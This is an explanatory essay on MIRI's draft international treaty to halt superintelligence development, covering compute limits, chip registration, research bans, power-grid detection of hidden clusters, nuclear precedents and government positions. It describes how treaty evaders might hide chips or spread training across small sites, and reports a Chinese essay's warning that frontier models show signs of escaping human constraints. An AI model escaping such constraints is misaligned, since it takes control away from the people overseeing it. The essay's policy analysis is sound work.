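Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement has no end date or threshold, and it does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. That probably made it easier to sign, but a government that fully agreed with it would still not know what to forbid.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed answer, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. MIRI wants the agreement to cover every country because it expects partial halts to fail quickly. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if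 the United States stopped alone. If only those two countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The rules for a training run depend on how many operations it takes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Developers submit code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and need written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
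| Above $10^{24}$ | Forbidden |
| Above $10^{23}$, for further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. Training GPT-4 probably took about 20 times the maximum, and training DeepSeek-V3 took three times the maximum. MIRI set the maximum below the current frontier because better methods will make future models of the same size more capable. People could keep using existing models.

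Anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site. Each country would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where available. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track their output.

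Each country would punish violations by its own companies and researchers. If a government broke the rules, the council could demand closer monitoring, require it to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage, seize or bomb its data centres. This would also apply to countries that had never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first.

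The draft is weakest at dealing with cheating by one of the two leading countries. A country can request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but the council has to approve it unanimously. Since the United States and China are the council's only initial members, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would then have to ignore it or confront a nuclear power. The treaty also commits countries not to retaliate against a justified strike on a data centre, a promise the United States and China seem very unlikely to keep.

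### Why the draft restricts research

Limits on chips would work well at first. An H100 does about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so 16 of them, kept busy 40% of the time, do

$$16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 6.3 \times 10^{15}$$

operations a second. They would take about five years to reach the forbidden $10^{24}$. MIRI's own figure is two years, because it assumes 50% use and less precise arithmetic that the chips perform twice as fast. In either case, someone with the largest unregistered cluster would need a long time to break the rule alone.

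Better methods would erode this protection. If they improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a result that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take $10^{24}$ after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 6} \approx 2.6$$

years. MIRI assumes a threefold improvement, which makes it 4.2 years. Developers could then match today's result without exceeding the limit. After about three years at the sixfold rate, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could do it within a year, using MIRI's assumptions about their speed. After four and a half years, a single H100 would have enough computing power, though not necessarily enough memory. Progress would probably be slower than this under a treaty, since some improvements only help at large scale.

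Frontier models are already closer to these limits than many people thought. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with that limit would have allowed them. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, but if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold a year, a model that now takes $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations could be matched within MIRI's limit in a little over two years. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Inspectors would therefore need access to developers' records, because outside estimates are not accurate enough to enforce a limit.

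For these reasons the draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered sites, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited categories. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, could continue. US and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in restricted fields and track their employment, and might place auditors in organisations that seemed risky.

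MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It argues that few people would be affected, since the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them would have to check whether their next paper was legal. They would often find it hard to tell, because the same improvement in training can help both a chatbot and a medical system.

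American courts might not accept such a ban. The closest precedent is a law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. A similar rule for AI would cover far more people and useful work.

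Checking compliance would also be difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, both of which help inspectors. But the paper predicts that AI systems will take over much of the research, which would make a list of human experts much less useful.

### Finding hidden chips

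Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a limit on compute into three jobs: tracking new chips, monitoring the chips inspectors know about, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them.

Nobody has a full list of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to an owner, but doesn't necessarily know where they are. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with sales records and intelligence services could do much better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

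MIRI's plan is to register the largest clusters first, since they could break the rules fastest:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform $10^{24}$ operations | When MIRI expects to have it registered |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Most clusters would enter the register only shortly before they could finish a forbidden training run. The timetable is also looser than the treaty's, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

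A bigger problem is that the table treats each cluster separately. Developers can train a model at many sites by giving each site its own copy and occasionally combining the improvements over the internet. If this wasted no compute, 100 unregistered clusters of 16 chips each could perform $10^{24}$ operations in about a week. The draft forbids this. It also makes such training harder by limiting each unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which restricts the model's size because every site has to hold a complete copy.

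Satellites would not find sites this small. They reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Monitoring electricity use is more promising. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, so they are unlikely to be hidden on an ordinary home connection. A business is a more plausible hiding place, but most businesses use much less electricity at night, while a training run continues around the clock.

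Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at roughly 4,000 sites, and Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The local utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A careful evader could hide the chips behind the electricity meter of a factory or another large customer. Parshall assumes this works if the customer uses at least five times as much electricity as the chips. Finding these sites would take physical inspections, in many scenarios around 30,000 a year, which is about as many as the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, already carries out. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power.

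Large secret projects are much easier to catch than small ones. Parshall estimates that a run of $10^{27}$ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s, or 1,250 sites with 16 each. If inspectors had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding each site in a given year, their chance of finding at least one over two years would be $1 - 0.999^{2500}$, or about 92%. With 100 sites that operate for one year, the chance falls below 10%, though this smaller network could still exceed MIRI's limit many times over.

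Most of this evidence concerns private evaders in a country whose government wants to catch them. A government running its own secret project could put the chips on a military base and falsify the electricity records. Other countries would have to rely on spies, satellites and defectors, which work best against large projects.

### Watching the chips that inspectors know about

Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity and network traffic. They could also rerun part of a job to check that the operator had described it honestly. If these checks didn't convince them, they could have the chips switched off. These measures would be expensive, but most would need no new technology.

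AI training repeats the same steps, so its power use follows a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this pattern with a meter outside the chips. The detector was designed and tested with simulated data, so it may do worse in a real data centre, particularly if the operator tries to disguise the pattern.

Chips could eventually report their own location and what they are doing. MIRI cites an estimate that a reporting system able to resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions could be ready within months. Owners of existing chips could refuse to install the software. MIRI thinks retrofitting those chips could take another year or two, even if inspectors already knew where they were.

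People are another source of information, and one that governments could use sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. These programmes would offer whistleblowers protection, such as asylum, and a way to report that resists state surveillance. A secret data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them could report it. A small group with a shared goal would be harder to expose.

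None of these methods is reliable enough alone, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining six layers of checks on chips, around them and among staff. A violator who fooled a power meter, for example, would still have to keep every employee quiet.

MIRI's draft has a gap that has become more serious since its publication. It restricts training but lets people run existing models, because MIRI assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research. A year later, OpenAI's agents were already speeding up the company's research. A treaty signed now would therefore have to check what existing models were being used for. MIRI says controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

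The cost of this checking could determine how long a treaty lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two rival countries that will honour a pause only while each gains more from it than the monitoring costs. In one example, the pause can last 18.9 months. If the countries also do equal amounts of safety research and can verify it, the pause can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but even the longest is far short of the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might need.

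### What nuclear treaties can teach

Rivals that distrusted each other have agreed to limit dangerous technology before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to inspections on their territory held up arms control for years. The first agreements, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites, seismographs and spies instead. Inspectors later carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years of START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

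An AI treaty could begin as nuclear arms control did, with limits that satellites can check, in this case on data centres. But nuclear arms control took about two decades to move from satellite monitoring to START's inspections, and over a similar period better methods could make small, hidden clusters very capable.

The amount of inspection would depend on the treaty's threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras. An organisation of similar size should be able to watch several hundred large data centres, but it could not visit all of the roughly 943,000 American commercial buildings that use as much electricity as a 16-chip cluster.

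Nuclear inspectors also have something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Only one was banned, and inspectors could tell which by measuring them. No comparable test can show whether an AI model will be harmful. MIRI avoids this problem by counting chips and operations, but these indicate danger only roughly, and less accurately each year as methods improve.

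Even successful arms treaties do not last forever. Finke notes that START had a 15-year term that could be extended, and let a country leave with six months' notice. MIRI wants an AI treaty with no end date and much harsher conditions for leaving. It acknowledges as a warning that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, is a more encouraging example. It is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it follows the treaty's rules and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for AI, which might spare China and the United States a dispute over Taiwan's status.

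### Where governments stand

The United States currently opposes such a treaty. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his September 2026 speech at the United Nations, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing".

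The US government has been more willing to talk to China about accidents. The two countries agreed on a hotline in September. In early October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). MIRI's plan puts secure communication between senior officials in its early stages, well before any limit on training. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it doesn't require either country to slow AI development.

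In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that Chinese leaders might be open to negotiations, but it does not commit them to limiting AI development or letting in American inspectors.

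Other initiatives that month were broader but weak. France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call had no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera, though he can't require them to.

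The public seems more cautious than governments. A comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. That is strong support for the principle behind the October 2025 statement, but people may feel differently about a treaty that also bans some research and allows air strikes on data centres. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

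### Does a ban need a surveillance state?

In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause in the largest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks had preferred narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to existing models and train specialised ones, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. During the pause, they could also make their models more secure and help repair critical infrastructure.

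Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

This seems exaggerated for the pause that Hendrycks described, at least at first. The largest runs take place in a few enormous data centres with well-known owners. Even MIRI's much lower limit would not affect ordinary computer owners, because hardly any individual owns 16 H100s. Inspectors could also largely rule out homes by their electricity use. AI researchers would have the most to fear, because officials would monitor their work and employment.

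Hodak's objection becomes much stronger if the pause is indefinite and research continues. As methods improve, governments would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. MIRI considers that morally undesirable and doubts it is possible. It proposes monitoring thousands of researchers now so that governments never need to monitor millions of computers. But if research continues in secret, or AI systems carry it out, governments could end up monitoring both researchers and home computers.

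MIRI also argues that having no treaty would be worse for freedom. It expects that a private company would then build superintelligence, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is near therefore has a good reason to accept some surveillance, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be giving up privacy and scientific freedom now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.
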